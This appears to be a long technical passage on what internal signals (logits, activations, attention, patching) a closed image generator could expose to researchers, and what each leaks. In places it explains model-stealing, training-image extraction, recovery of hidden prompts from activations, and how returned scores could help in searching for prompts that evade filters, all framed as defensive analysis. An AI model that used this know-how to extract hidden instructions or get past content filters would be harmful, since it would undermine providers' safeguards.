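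Returning the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each position also conceals the width fairly well. Those tokens change from one position to the next, but 20 scores aren't enough to determine a vector with thousands of entries, so nearly any matrix could explain them. Which tokens rank highest still reveals some information. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found that complete rankings, without any scores, are enough to recover a language model's final layer approximately. Returning only a sufficiently short list of top tokens prevents this recovery.

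This protection can fail if the API also lets customers add token biases. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can then expose the original logits, even if the API returns only the chosen token. Subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias removed the leak in their tests. Providers of image APIs have little reason to offer token biases.

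Adding noise to the scores does not reliably hide a model's width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with a width of 64. More noise made the recovered matrix less accurate, but the estimated width was correct at every noise level, even when the noise was about as large as the logits. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the logits specifically to disrupt the estimate of the rank. A provider could also add invented dimensions, as Carlini and colleagues did to make a 768-wide model look 1,024 wide.

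The attack gives a provider some reason to worry, because the width gives competitors a rough idea of the model's size, and the final matrix would help them interpret activations from earlier layers if they also had those. But the attack recovers only one layer. In Khilar's toy example, 87.5 percent of the parameters in one matrix of the layer below could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them.

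The leak is also useful. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the pattern of possible logits identifies a model, so outsiders can use it to detect unannounced updates. A researcher who generates 2,880 pictures over several days would want to know that the model hadn't changed. The 2026 work on rankings suggests that a list of top tokens can be long enough to identify a language model but too short to reveal its final layer. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds a related structure in logits over whole sequences, which researchers might be able to use to extract features without seeing the weights.

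### Recognizing training images

The risk to training data is more serious. *Membership inference* means testing whether a particular picture was in a model's training set. A model usually assigns slightly higher probability to pictures it was trained on than to new ones, and scores reveal that difference.

*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński et al., 2025) tested this on generators that take a category instead of a written prompt, all trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labeled photographs. For each model, the researchers took 10,000 images from the training set and 10,000 from outside it, and compared each token's probability with and without the category. This is nearly the same calculation as the log-ratio for "red".

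When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the new images, the test detected 94.57 percent of the training images of the largest next-scale model. The best result for a diffusion model was 6.38 percent.

| Generator | Training images detected | Training images extracted |
|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 (next-scale) | 94.57% | 698 |
| RAR-XXL (token by token) | 49.80% | 36 |
| MAR-H (with a diffusion head) | 3.40% | 5 |

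The type of generator doesn't fully explain these differences. A smaller next-scale model of the same design, with 310 million parameters instead of 2.1 billion, leaked only 3.05 percent, less than the model with a diffusion head. The attacks on the two families also differed, and the one for autoregressive models may have been better. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked this by running one simple attack on both families. It worked better than chance on the autoregressive models but no better than chance on the diffusion models, so part of the gap is probably real.

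A commercial generator trains on far more pictures and takes written prompts, so the 94.57 percent figure is a poor guide to the result on such a model. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite earlier work that found membership tests to be of severely limited use on models with large training sets.

Even a test this good doesn't prove much about one picture. If someone checks 100,000 pictures, of which 100 were in the training set, the test flags about 95 of those 100 but also about 999 of the others, so fewer than one in ten flagged pictures is a real match. Testing a whole collection works much better. For the largest next-scale model, four images were enough to show that a set came from the training data, while diffusion models required at least 200. A photographer could use this to find out whether a company had trained on their work, which is one reason a company might not want to allow it.

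The extraction experiment went further and made the models reproduce training images:

1. Run each training image through the model and count how many of its tokens the model predicts correctly.
2. Keep the five best-predicted images in each category, 5,000 in total.
3. Give the model the first few tokens of each image and let it generate the rest, always choosing the most likely token.
4. Compare the result with the original.

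This produced 698 near-copies from the largest next-scale model. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a diffusion model that had to generate 175 million images to find 50. The researchers already had the training images, so the experiment shows that the model memorized them, but not that someone who had never seen them could retrieve them.

These attacks require more than scores. An outsider also has to submit a picture or its tokens:

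| Purpose | Needs scores? | Needs to submit a picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the effect of "red" in a new picture | Yes | No |
| Test whether a picture was in the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Find pictures that the model may have memorized | Only the top token at each position | Yes |
| Make the model complete a memorized picture | No | Yes, its first tokens |

So researchers can still do the cube test even if a provider refuses both to score uploaded pictures and to continue from tokens that a customer supplies. If the generator reproduces a training image unprompted, unusually low information across the whole picture could still reveal the copying.

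Noise is a possible defense here too. When Kowalczuk and colleagues added it to the logits of the models with codebooks, it weakened the attacks but made the pictures much worse. An API can avoid this by generating the picture from the exact logits and adding noise only to the copy of the logits it returns. The noise should be the same each time someone requests the same scores, because otherwise they could remove it by averaging repeated responses.

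### What the top 20 scores contain

Short lists of scores hide the width, but they can still reveal what went into the model. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, studied this in models that answer questions about images. They showed each model a scene with several simple objects and asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", which it had to answer in one word. Then they trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict other facts about the scene from the scores for that word.

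With only the top 20 scores visible, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B guessed the object's color correctly 48 percent of the time, where chance is about 12 percent. It got the size right 67 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. With the scores for several hundred tokens, accuracy on color rose to 85 percent, as high as with the model's internal activations. The scores also leaked properties that the question hadn't mentioned. Facts about other objects were much harder to recover from 20 scores, and often impossible. In two of the tasks, the probes beat chance after only 100 queries and improved little after about 5,000.

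These models read images and produce text, so the exact numbers don't apply to generators, but the concern does. The scores for an image token could contain traces of everything the generator received, including a rewritten prompt or a hidden safety instruction. An interface that returned 20 scores per position would return 81,920 numbers for a picture with 4,096 positions, compared with 20 for a one-word answer. Scores can also help people search for prompts that evade filters, since a small change in a score can show that a new wording is closer to working.

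### What to return instead

Raw logits would be hard for researchers to interpret in any case, because each score belongs to a numbered codebook entry, such as 9,137, that means nothing without the tokenizer. The provider of a closed generator is unlikely to release the tokenizer. Scores from a language model are easier to interpret because each one belongs to a piece of text that anyone can read.

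Log-ratios for the user's own words would be far more useful. The provider deletes one word at a time from the text the generator received, scores the finished picture again, and returns a 16-by-16 map for each word. The example prompt takes eleven passes, one with the full prompt and ten with a word deleted. Any hidden text is present in both runs, so its direct effect largely cancels out, and the user never sees a separate column for it. For a diffusion model, the provider uses the denoising error instead. The format is the same for every kind of generator, although credit concentrated along the upper left edges of objects would still suggest that a model works row by row.

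The provider can also return an entropy map of the same size. Entropy isn't a linear function of the final vector, so the rank argument doesn't apply to it. A small map also hides the true size of the token grid. The provider should leave this map out for generators without a codebook, because denoising error has no equivalent of the 14-bit maximum, so the numbers wouldn't be comparable.

To show the alternatives to the chosen token, the provider could sort the codebook by color and return the total probability of each of, say, eight color groups. At the first patch of the cube, this might be 70 percent for reddish tokens and 5 percent for bluish ones. The grouping would be rough, since a token's appearance depends partly on its neighbors, but a researcher would learn more from it than from 20 unnamed scores. The provider should return all of these outputs only after the picture has passed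 its final check.

Coarse rounding reduces what anyone can extract from the remaining numbers, but the provider should add up the patch values in each cell of the map before rounding. If the cube covers 100 patches and "red" adds 0.3 bits at each, the word adds 30 bits in total, but rounding each patch to the nearest whole bit would turn every value into zero. For the cube test, the provider could return just two rounded totals, one for the cube and one for the sphere.

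## Residual-stream activations at chosen layers

Activations, unlike logits, exist in every kind of generator and at every layer, so a researcher can look in them for the cube's color or position long before either reaches the output. They also reveal more about the model than attention maps or logits do.

### Labeling the vectors

In a diffusion transformer, each activation vector belongs to a layer, a denoising step and an image position. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 layers, so a 28-step run produces 672 vectors for every position, or twice as many if the provider saves both passes of classifier-free guidance.

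A row-by-row generator normally processes each position once, so the layer and position are enough to identify an activation. But the model uses the vector at position 40 to predict token 41, so it isn't obvious which patch the vector describes. *REAR* (2025) compares a generator's activations with the codebook vectors of both the current token and the next one.

For a next-scale generator, the label on each activation also needs to include the scale. Layer and scale labels can reveal which model produced an activation. According to *ToProVAR* (2026), Infinity-2B has 32 layers and 11 scales, while Infinity-8B has 40 layers and 13 scales, so of the two, only Infinity-8B could produce a vector from layer 35. A provider can avoid this by giving relative depth instead of a layer number, such as "50 percent of the way through the network".

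The provider should also specify whether it returns the stream itself or a layer's *update*, meaning what that layer added to the stream.

### Choosing layers when depths differ

Matching layers by relative depth, such as layer 12 of a 24-layer open model with layer 20 of a 40-layer closed one, may pair layers that do different jobs. *LayerSync* (2025) found three groups of layers in a diffusion transformer: early layers that focus on local features, middle layers that focus on global features, and final layers that convert the result back into a latent. Image features were most useful for recognizing content just before the final group. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found the best features of an autoregressive vision model in its middle layers, while features in most other vision transformers kept improving with depth. A layer 80 percent of the way through could therefore be near the peak in a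 diffusion model and well past it in an autoregressive one.

Even among diffusion models, layers with similar effects can be in different places. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) describes an experiment that generates two pictures in parallel and inserts one layer's activations from the first into the second, for each layer in turn. Almost all the diffusion models had some layers that mainly affected structure, others content, and others surface details and color. In most models the content layers came before the surface layers, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 they came after them.

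Schaerf uses this against the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that large models converge on similar internal representations. Schaerf argues that the models may have similar components but arrange them differently. This seems a better argument against matching layers by depth than against the hypothesis, which is about what the representations have in common, not where they are.

Matching layers by what they contain is safer. The researcher uses half of the prompts to look for the cube's color at every layer, picks the best layer in each model, and compares those layers on the other half. The search should include the updates to the residual stream as well as the stream itself. In vision and language models, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found much larger gains from choosing both the layer and the component within it than from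 choosing only the best layer of the residual stream.

### Probes

A *linear probe* is a classifier that uses only weighted sums of the activations:

p = softmax(W·h + b)

The researcher trains the probe's parameters, W and b, on pictures with known answers, leaves the generator unchanged, and tests the probe on new pictures. In diffusion models, this can work before anything is visible. Tinaz and colleagues predicted a rough layout from the first step.

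*LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) used a linear probe on the autoregressive Janus-Pro. The probe identified the color of the finished object 67.1 percent of the time, where chance among the ten colors is 10 percent. The activations may simply contain a copy of the color word in the prompt, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the model had planned the color. To check, a researcher could leave the color out of the prompt and see whether a probe still predicts the object's color.

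A probe may find a color in the activations that has little influence on the generated image. When Huang added the probe's color direction to the activations at the start of the image sequence, the direction overrode a conflicting color in the prompt only 26.7 percent of the time, about as often as a random direction did.

Probes are particularly useful for row-by-row generators, where a partial decode can't show an object that the model hasn't drawn yet. Take the earlier made-up case in which the cube's position was already 60 percent settled after six rows, although only background was visible. The researcher trains a probe to predict the cube's horizontal center from the activations in row 6, and computes

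explained share = 1 − (average squared error on new pictures) / (variance among fresh runs)

If the center varies with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the picture's width, and the probe's typical error is 8 percent, the probe explains 1 − (8/10)², or 36 percent, of the variance. Except by chance, no probe can explain more than the 60 percent limit given by the restart test, because the other 40 percent is variation among continuations of the same saved state. If a probe falls far below that limit, the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

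With 2,000 numbers per vector and only 144 prompts, a probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones. The test pictures should therefore come from prompts left out of training, not just from new seeds.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher already thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a list of features from the activations without being given any labels:

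s = TopK(A·(h − b)), h ≈ F·s + b

Each column of F is the direction of one feature, and s contains the strength of each feature in this vector. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. People then try to name each feature by looking at the pictures in which it is strongest.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on activations from SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can generate an image in a single step. They chose the four of its 11 prompt-reading transformer blocks that affected the picture most, and used the updates those blocks made across 1.5 million prompts. The best autoencoders had 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time. One block seemed to specialize in composition, another in details and a third in style.

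The features also carried over to the multi-step SDXL base model without retraining, and the autoencoders still explained most of the variation in its activations across 20 steps. But SDXL Turbo was distilled from SDXL (trained to imitate it in fewer steps), so this result gives little reason to expect features to carry over between models that different companies trained from scratch.

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders trained on the residual stream of FLUX.1, a larger model with 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99 percent of the features were *dead*, meaning they almost never activated. A few dozen directions contained most of the variance, and the autoencoder used nearly all its features on them. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance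 reduced the share of dead features to below 30 percent. A language model then described the features from example pictures and tried to recognize them in new ones. This worked better for the features than for individual neurons, but Shabalin and colleagues warn that the automatic check may reward simple properties such as color.

Both of those studies trained on single-step generation. In a longer run, most of what the activations contain at one step was already there at the step before, so it's hard to tell when a feature has its effect. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, addressed this in Stable Diffusion 1.5:

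1. Record the activations at six points in a 50-step run.
2. Predict each one from the previous one with a linear formula.
3. Subtract the prediction, which leaves only what is new at that point.
4. Train one autoencoder on the first activation and the five remainders together.

For 59 percent of the features, at least 60 percent of the squared change then fell in one of the five intervals, compared with 37 percent for an autoencoder trained on the raw activations. However, the activations themselves were reconstructed less accurately, with 47 percent of their variance explained instead of 58. When Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, the features that changed most showed when the switch had happened.

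A row-by-row generator doesn't produce such a series because it doesn't return to a patch. The nearest equivalent comes from a next-scale generator, which covers the same region at several scales.

The main obstacle for a closed model is the amount of data. Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 384 million vectors per block. At 1,280 two-byte numbers per vector, that is about a terabyte for one block. A smaller autoencoder can be enough for a single property. Huang's had only 256 features, and 148 of them responded to particular colors. The provider could train the autoencoder itself and return a 16-by-16 map for each of a few dozen named features. Outsiders would also need example pictures for each feature to check the names.

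### Reading a layer as tokens, pictures or words

In a generator with a codebook, a researcher can skip the remaining layers and apply the output matrix W directly to the vector from layer l:

zₗ = W·hₗ

This is the *logit lens*, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist in 2020. It gives the score each codebook entry would get if the network stopped at that layer. As with the final logits, an outsider couldn't interpret these scores without the tokenizer. If the model has a diffusion head, the provider could pass the early vector to the head instead.

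The logit lens can fail because earlier layers may store information in different directions than the last layer does. *LatentLens* (2026) found that in models that read images, the logit lens often produced word fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese tokens. Comparing the same activations with activations from known phrases gave much clearer descriptions.

A model may also leave unused some of the information that can be read from its activations. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) studied how the language model Gemma 3 answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The state's name could be read both at the city's name and where the model gave its answer, but changing it had an effect only at the city's name.

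A model that produces both text and images can turn its hidden states into pictures. The method in *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) inserts a hidden state into a new prompt, and the model's own image generator then produces a picture from that prompt. It works on Janus-Pro as well as on models that generate images by diffusion.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a diffusion model's activations. The language model receives activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at one point in the run, along with a question such as "What color is the capital letter A?" They trained it on activations from 500,000 generated images, with about 2.5 million questions and answers. Half of the 6,000 test questions were about things the prompt specified, and half were about things it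 left open.

At every step they tested, it answered both kinds better than a model of similar size that saw the partial decode from the same step. The difference was largest at step 6 of 28, when many details were still blurred or invisible. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly good at that step and improved little, while answers about textures, clothing and colors improved a lot. This fits the earlier evidence that layout settles first.

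Part of the advantage may come from training, because the comparison model seems to have had no practice with half-finished pictures. But the activations also mattered, since accuracy was consistently low when Yamamoto and colleagues left them out or replaced them with activations from other pictures. They also point out that a wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing, because the language model may have failed to extract it.

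Answers to questions about the activations would be a convenient output for a closed generator, since they have the same form whatever the architecture. The provider would have to restrict the questions, though, because someone could ask what the hidden instructions say as well as harmless questions like "Where is the cube?"

### Comparing models of different widths

A vector of 2,000 numbers can't be compared entry by entry with one of 4,000. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) instead measures how similar the prompts' activations are to one another within each model, then compares those similarities across models.

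Let X be a table with one row per prompt and one column per number in the first model's vectors, and let Y be the same for the second model. The matrix K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows in X, and L = YYᵀ does the same for Y. Both have one row and one column per prompt, so the widths no longer matter. In the form that *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) gives,

CKA = ⟨HKH, HLH⟩ / (‖HKH‖ · ‖HLH‖)

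Multiplying by H on both sides is equivalent to subtracting the average from each column of X or Y. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change it.

Here is a small case with made-up activations:

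| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "a red cube" | 1 | (1, 1) |
| "a green cube" | 0 | (0, −2) |
| "a blue cube" | −1 | (−1, 1) |

Every column already averages to zero. K has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and L has the rows (2, −2, 0), (−2, 4, −2) and (0, −2, 2). The products of matching entries add up to 4. ‖K‖ is 2 and ‖L‖ is √40, or about 6.3, so the CKA is 4 / (2 · 6.3), or about 0.32.

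That score is low even though model B contains everything in model A, since B's first number is the same as A's. It is low because B's second number varies more. Dividing the second number by ten raises the CKA above 0.99 without changing the information in B. In a model like FLUX.1, where a few dozen directions contain most of the variance, the score mainly reflects those directions, and the direction for "red" may not be among them.

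CKA can also be high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated models get higher scores the wider they are relative to the number of prompts. If the activations were independent random numbers with equal variance, two models of width d compared on n prompts would score roughly

d / (n + d)

With a width of 2,000 and 144 prompts, the chance score is 0.93. It is usually lower for real activations, which vary mostly in a few directions, but a raw CKA of 0.9 means little without knowing the chance score. Picking the best match among all pairs of layers raises the score further, more so for deeper models.

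Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with the same kind of shuffling as in the shuffled-prompt control. If the study reports the best pair of layers, it has to search for the best pair in each shuffle too. They then set a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed, and rescale the score s so that τ becomes 0 and 1 stays 1:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

A raw score of 0.95 with a threshold of 0.94 becomes 0.17.

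After this correction, most of the apparent growth in similarity between large vision and language models disappeared when measured by CKA, but it remained when measured only by whether the models agreed on which items were nearest neighbors. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove the effect, so the broader question is still open. Both measures are worth reporting for the cube prompts. With 144 prompts and ten neighbors each, the neighbor score has a chance level of 10/143, or 7 percent, regardless of width.

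The rows also have to correspond across models. Position 300 may show the cube in one model's picture and the table in another's, so the researcher should average the activations over the patches that show the cube, and then over the 20 seeds.

Even a good CKA score doesn't show what two models have in common. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) developed a method that predicts the strength of each concept in one vision model from the activations of another. If the prediction works for sky but not for the tail of a blue jay, the models share only the first concept. To compare a closed generator with an open model this way, a researcher would need only the concept strengths from the provider, because the full activations can come from the open model.

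### Autoregressive and diffusion models of text

There doesn't seem to be a study that compares the activations of autoregressive and diffusion image generators in this way. The closest precedent is about text. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared three language models of similar size:

- Qwen2.5, which is autoregressive;
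- LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch;
- Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights.

Cosine similarity between neighboring layers measures how much the residual stream changes direction from one layer to the next. In LLaDA, it stayed above 0.95 through layer 13. (If an update is at right angles to the stream, a similarity of 0.95 means the update is about a third as long as the stream.) Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream had such a stretch, and Dream, despite its diffusion training, closely followed Qwen2.5's pattern.

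The differences also affected performance. LLaDA kept 94 percent of its score on a set of math problems when Goel and colleagues skipped six of its layers, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42 percent when they skipped four.

Goel and colleagues attribute the pattern to diffusion training, but LLaDA is their only diffusion model trained from scratch, so the pattern could be specific to LLaDA. The result for Dream is more useful for planning an image study, because it suggests that if a closed diffusion generator started from an autoregressive model's weights, its activations might resemble those of autoregressive models. The provider should therefore disclose what the model started from as well as how it generates images.

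The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three autoregressive language models had higher CKA with each other than with an encoder that reads text in both directions, but the nearest-neighbor measure didn't separate the two groups.

### What activations give away

Anyone who receives a raw activation vector can find the model's width by counting the entries. Padding the vectors with linear combinations of their real entries doesn't hide the width, because the rank of a collection of vectors stays the same, as with logits.

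Activations can also reveal the prompt, including any hidden text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard autoregressive language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed vector at the first position, keeps that token, and does the same at the next position.

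In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) searched for the input text by gradual adjustment and concluded that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the text itself.

Both methods require running the model on candidate texts, which outsiders normally can't do with a closed model. But many diffusion models use an open network such as CLIP or T5 to encode prompts. If a closed generator used an open autoregressive encoder and the provider returned its activations, an attacker could test candidates on their own computer. The token-by-token search doesn't work directly on image positions in a diffusion transformer, because each position depends on the whole prompt at once.

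The provider should never return activations from prompt positions. Withholding them reduces the risk of exposing hidden text but doesn't remove it, because that text also affects activations at image positions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, 2025) recovered hidden prompts from language models' output probabilities alone, and in one case raised the share recovered exactly from 17 to 60 percent.

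Exposing the residual stream both before and after a layer is a risk because a competitor can use the two to train a copy of that layer directly, without learning the whole network from finished pictures. A typical transformer layer of width 2,000 has about 12 · 2,000², or 48 million, weights. One pass over 4,096 image positions returns 8.2 million numbers for that layer, so six passes return as many numbers as there are weights. A usable copy would need many more because neighboring patches are similar, but generating a single picture in 50 steps already provides 50 passes.

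If the two returned layers are ten apart, a competitor trying to copy the model has to fit ten layers at once, without activations from the layers in between to check against. Returning only some of the positions also makes copying harder, because attention depends on all of them.

Yamamoto and colleagues' results show that activations from step 6 can reveal a picture's content before it is visible, so the interface must withhold them until the final check, as it does the other outputs. Activations can also help people search for prompts that evade filters, because they can compare a new wording's activations with those of a forbidden prompt.

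### Scrambling the values

A provider might hope to reduce these risks by scrambling the activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) studied a related idea. They randomly renumbered GPT-2's vocabulary, trained a new 124-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of the renumbered text, and compared it with the ordinary GPT-2 on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the next word should be "Mary".

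Both models followed the same main steps, moving information about the names from the repeated name to the end of the sentence. The ordinary model had mostly finished this by layer 8 of 12, while the other model was still changing the result in layers 9 to 11. The other model's attention heads also had less distinct roles. Two heads in layer 9 that clearly helped the ordinary model did not consistently help the other model when the researchers swapped the heads' outputs between runs.

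The renumbering may not have caused these differences. A new model starts with random vectors for all its tokens, so which number belongs to which word makes no difference to training. The ordinary GPT-2 also learned from different text. A third model, trained on the same text as the renumbered one but with normal numbering, would show whether renumbering had any effect.

The study didn't scramble the activations themselves, and doing that appears to offer little protection. Florencio and Barton cite an attack that recovered about 100 percent of prompts from activations in shuffled order. What happens to the research is easy to derive. Suppose the provider applies the same secret rotation Q to every vector (shuffling the entries is a special case). The similarity matrix becomes

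(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

so the CKA is exactly the same. Linear probes work just as well after retraining, and the width is still visible. Only methods that combine the activations with other parts of the model, such as the logit lens, stop working.

### Similarity matrices and random projections

CKA uses only two similarity matrices, K for the closed model and L for the open one, so the provider can return K without releasing the activation vectors. For 144 prompts, K has 20,736 entries, whatever the size of the model. The researcher computes L from the open model and gets the exact CKA. They can also train probes for properties of whole prompts, because K determines the averaged vectors up to a rotation.

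However, a similarity matrix still reveals the model's width if it covers more prompts than that width, because K has the same rank as X. In the small example, every row of K is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so K has rank 1, which is model A's width. For a model with a width of 2,000, a matrix over 2,200 suitably varied prompts would have 2,200 rows but a rank of only 2,000.

Limiting each request to 144 prompts doesn't prevent this. An outsider could split 2,200 prompts into 31 groups of up to 72 and request every pair of groups, which takes 465 requests. Every pair of prompts would then appear together in at least one request, so the outsider could assemble the full matrix. Random differences between runs would blur the result but might not hide it.

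The provider should instead compute one matrix for a fixed, public list of 144 prompts and give everyone the same copy. Its rank can't exceed 144, so it shows only that the width is probably at least 144. Attackers can't use it to test their own prompts, but researchers can't either, so they would need to agree on the list with the provider in advance.

A *random projection* allows more freedom. The provider multiplies each vector by a fixed table R of random numbers, with 2,000 rows and, say, 200 columns, and returns the 200 results. If the entries of R have mean zero and variance 1/200, the dot product of two projected vectors equals, on average, the dot product of the original vectors. For two unrelated vectors of length 1, the typical error is 1/√200, or about 0.07.

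These errors make the CKA too low. If about 30 directions share the variance equally, projecting one model's activations to 200 numbers lowers the score by about 7 percent. The researcher should project the open models' activations to 200 numbers as well, so that roughly the same bias affects every pair. Probes still work, though less accurately.

The projected vectors have a rank of at most 200, which hides the width of the residual stream as long as the projection R stays the same for every request and every customer. If R varied, an outsider could collect eleven different projections of the same 2,200 prompts and place them side by side in a table with 2,200 columns. The table's rank would stop at 2,000, which would reveal the width.

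## Changing internal values and regenerating the image

Partial decodes, maps, scores and activations let a researcher read what a generator computes, but a readable value may have no effect on the picture. Suppose a generator stores the cube's color in two numbers, both 1 for red and 0 for green, but its later layers use only the first. A probe trained on the second number would always predict the color correctly. But if the cube were red, setting the second number to 0 would leave it red, while setting the first to 0 would turn it green. To find out which values affect the picture, a researcher has to change them and let the generator finish.

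### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces a value in one run with the corresponding value from another. For the color of the cube, it works like this:

1. Run the generator on "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" and store its activations. This is the *donor* run.
2. Run it on "a green cube to the left of a blue sphere" with the same seed. This is the *receiver* run.
3. Repeat the receiver run, but at one layer, overwrite the vectors at chosen positions with the donor's.
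4. Let the generator finish, and measure how red the cube is.

For layer l and step t, *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), which patches language models, writes the change as

hₗ,ₜ (receiver) ← hₗ,ₜ (donor)

Generation then continues from the changed state, so all later layers and steps can respond to it. A simple score for the result is

effect = (patched − receiver) / (donor − receiver)

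Here each term is the cube's redness in that run, say the share of its pixels that a color classifier labels red. The score is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if the cube became as red as the donor's. With made-up numbers:

| What the researcher copies | Redness of the cube | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0% |
| The donor's vectors at the cube's 100 patches | 0.77 | 80% |
| The donor's vectors at 100 random patches elsewhere | 0.08 | 3% |
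| Vectors at the cube's patches from a green run with another seed | 0.07 | 2% |

The donor's own redness is 0.95. The third row is the control for position, and the fourth is the control for whether any disturbance at the cube would have changed its color. The researcher should also measure the sphere, since a patch that turns everything red is weak evidence about the cube. With 20 seeds, it's better to average the numerator and denominator separately before dividing, because otherwise one pair in which the donor's cube came out greenish could dominate the result.

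Copying vectors from the red run into the green one tests whether they are enough to make the cube red, while copying from green into red tests whether the red cube depends on the vectors they replace. If the model stores the color in several places, the first patch might turn the cube red while the second leaves it red.

The effects of patches near the output are easy to misinterpret because the last vectors determine the picture directly. Huang copied the final vectors at every image position in LlamaGen-XL and got exactly the donor's picture, so a large effect at that point shows only that the patching code works.

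### What patches show in autoregressive generators

Adding the probe's color direction at the start of Janus-Pro's image sequence had little effect. When Huang added it across the whole sequence, it overrode the prompt's color in nearly all trials, so the model does respond to this direction later in the sequence.

Huang then patched pairs such as "a red car" and "a blue car", and counted how often the receiver's picture took on the donor's property:

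| Property | Matching donor, whole picture | Unrelated donor, whole picture | Matching donor, start only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 96% | 21% | 8% |
| Size | 77% | 45% | 14% |
| Material | 91% | 17% | 0% |

An unrelated donor differs in some other property, for example size when the test is about color. Huang attributes the 45 percent for size to a noisy measurement. The last column is a weak control because the smaller color test defines the start as the first 11 of 576 tokens, less than half of the top row. A patch that small might have little effect anywhere in the image. Bands of equal size make a fairer comparison. Copying rows 5 to 8 of the 24 flipped the color in 37 percent of pairs, while copying either of the two bands in the bottom eight rows never did.

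These experiments also give some of the missing evidence on when row-by-row generators settle layout. Huang copied increasingly long stretches from the start of the sequence and recorded the length at which half the pictures had flipped. In LlamaGen-XL this took 16 of 256 tokens for position and 64 for color. In Lumina-mGPT 2.0, another open autoregressive generator, it took 33 percent of the sequence for position and 50 percent for color. Position also settled before color in Janus-Pro, but its position result comes from only three usable pairs. In LlamaGen-XL, the number of objects didn't clearly settle before color and the presence of a second object settled late, so "layout first" is too broad a summary.

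If LlamaGen-XL uses the usual 16-by-16 grid, its first 16 tokens are the top row. Copying the final vectors there in effect makes the generator draw the donor's top row. This swapped the objects' sides in half of the pairs, although some objects may already have reached the top row. A provider could therefore support this experiment by letting researchers replace tokens, without exposing any activations.

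### Overwriting attention maps

An early example of this kind of intervention came from image editing. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), Hertz, Mokady and colleagues wanted to change one word of a prompt while keeping the rest of the picture. Reusing the seed wasn't enough, because changing a word often produced a completely different composition in Imagen, Google's diffusion model.

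Their method runs both prompts side by side with the same seed. At each step, it replaces the new prompt's attention weights with those from the original prompt, but keeps the new prompt's value vectors:

output = M_original · V_new

M is the table of weights between patches and words, and V contains the value vectors. In the cube example, patches that attended to "red" would attend just as strongly to "green", so the cube should stay in place and change color. In the paper's examples, a lemon cake became other kinds of cake with the same overall shape.

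Using the original attention weights at every step can constrain the picture too much. In one case, a picture that should have shown a car still showed a bicycle. Hertz and colleagues therefore use the original weights only up to a chosen step, which works because the early steps mostly determine the composition. This finding agrees with later evidence on Stable Diffusion, and it comes from changing the model's internal values instead of reading them.

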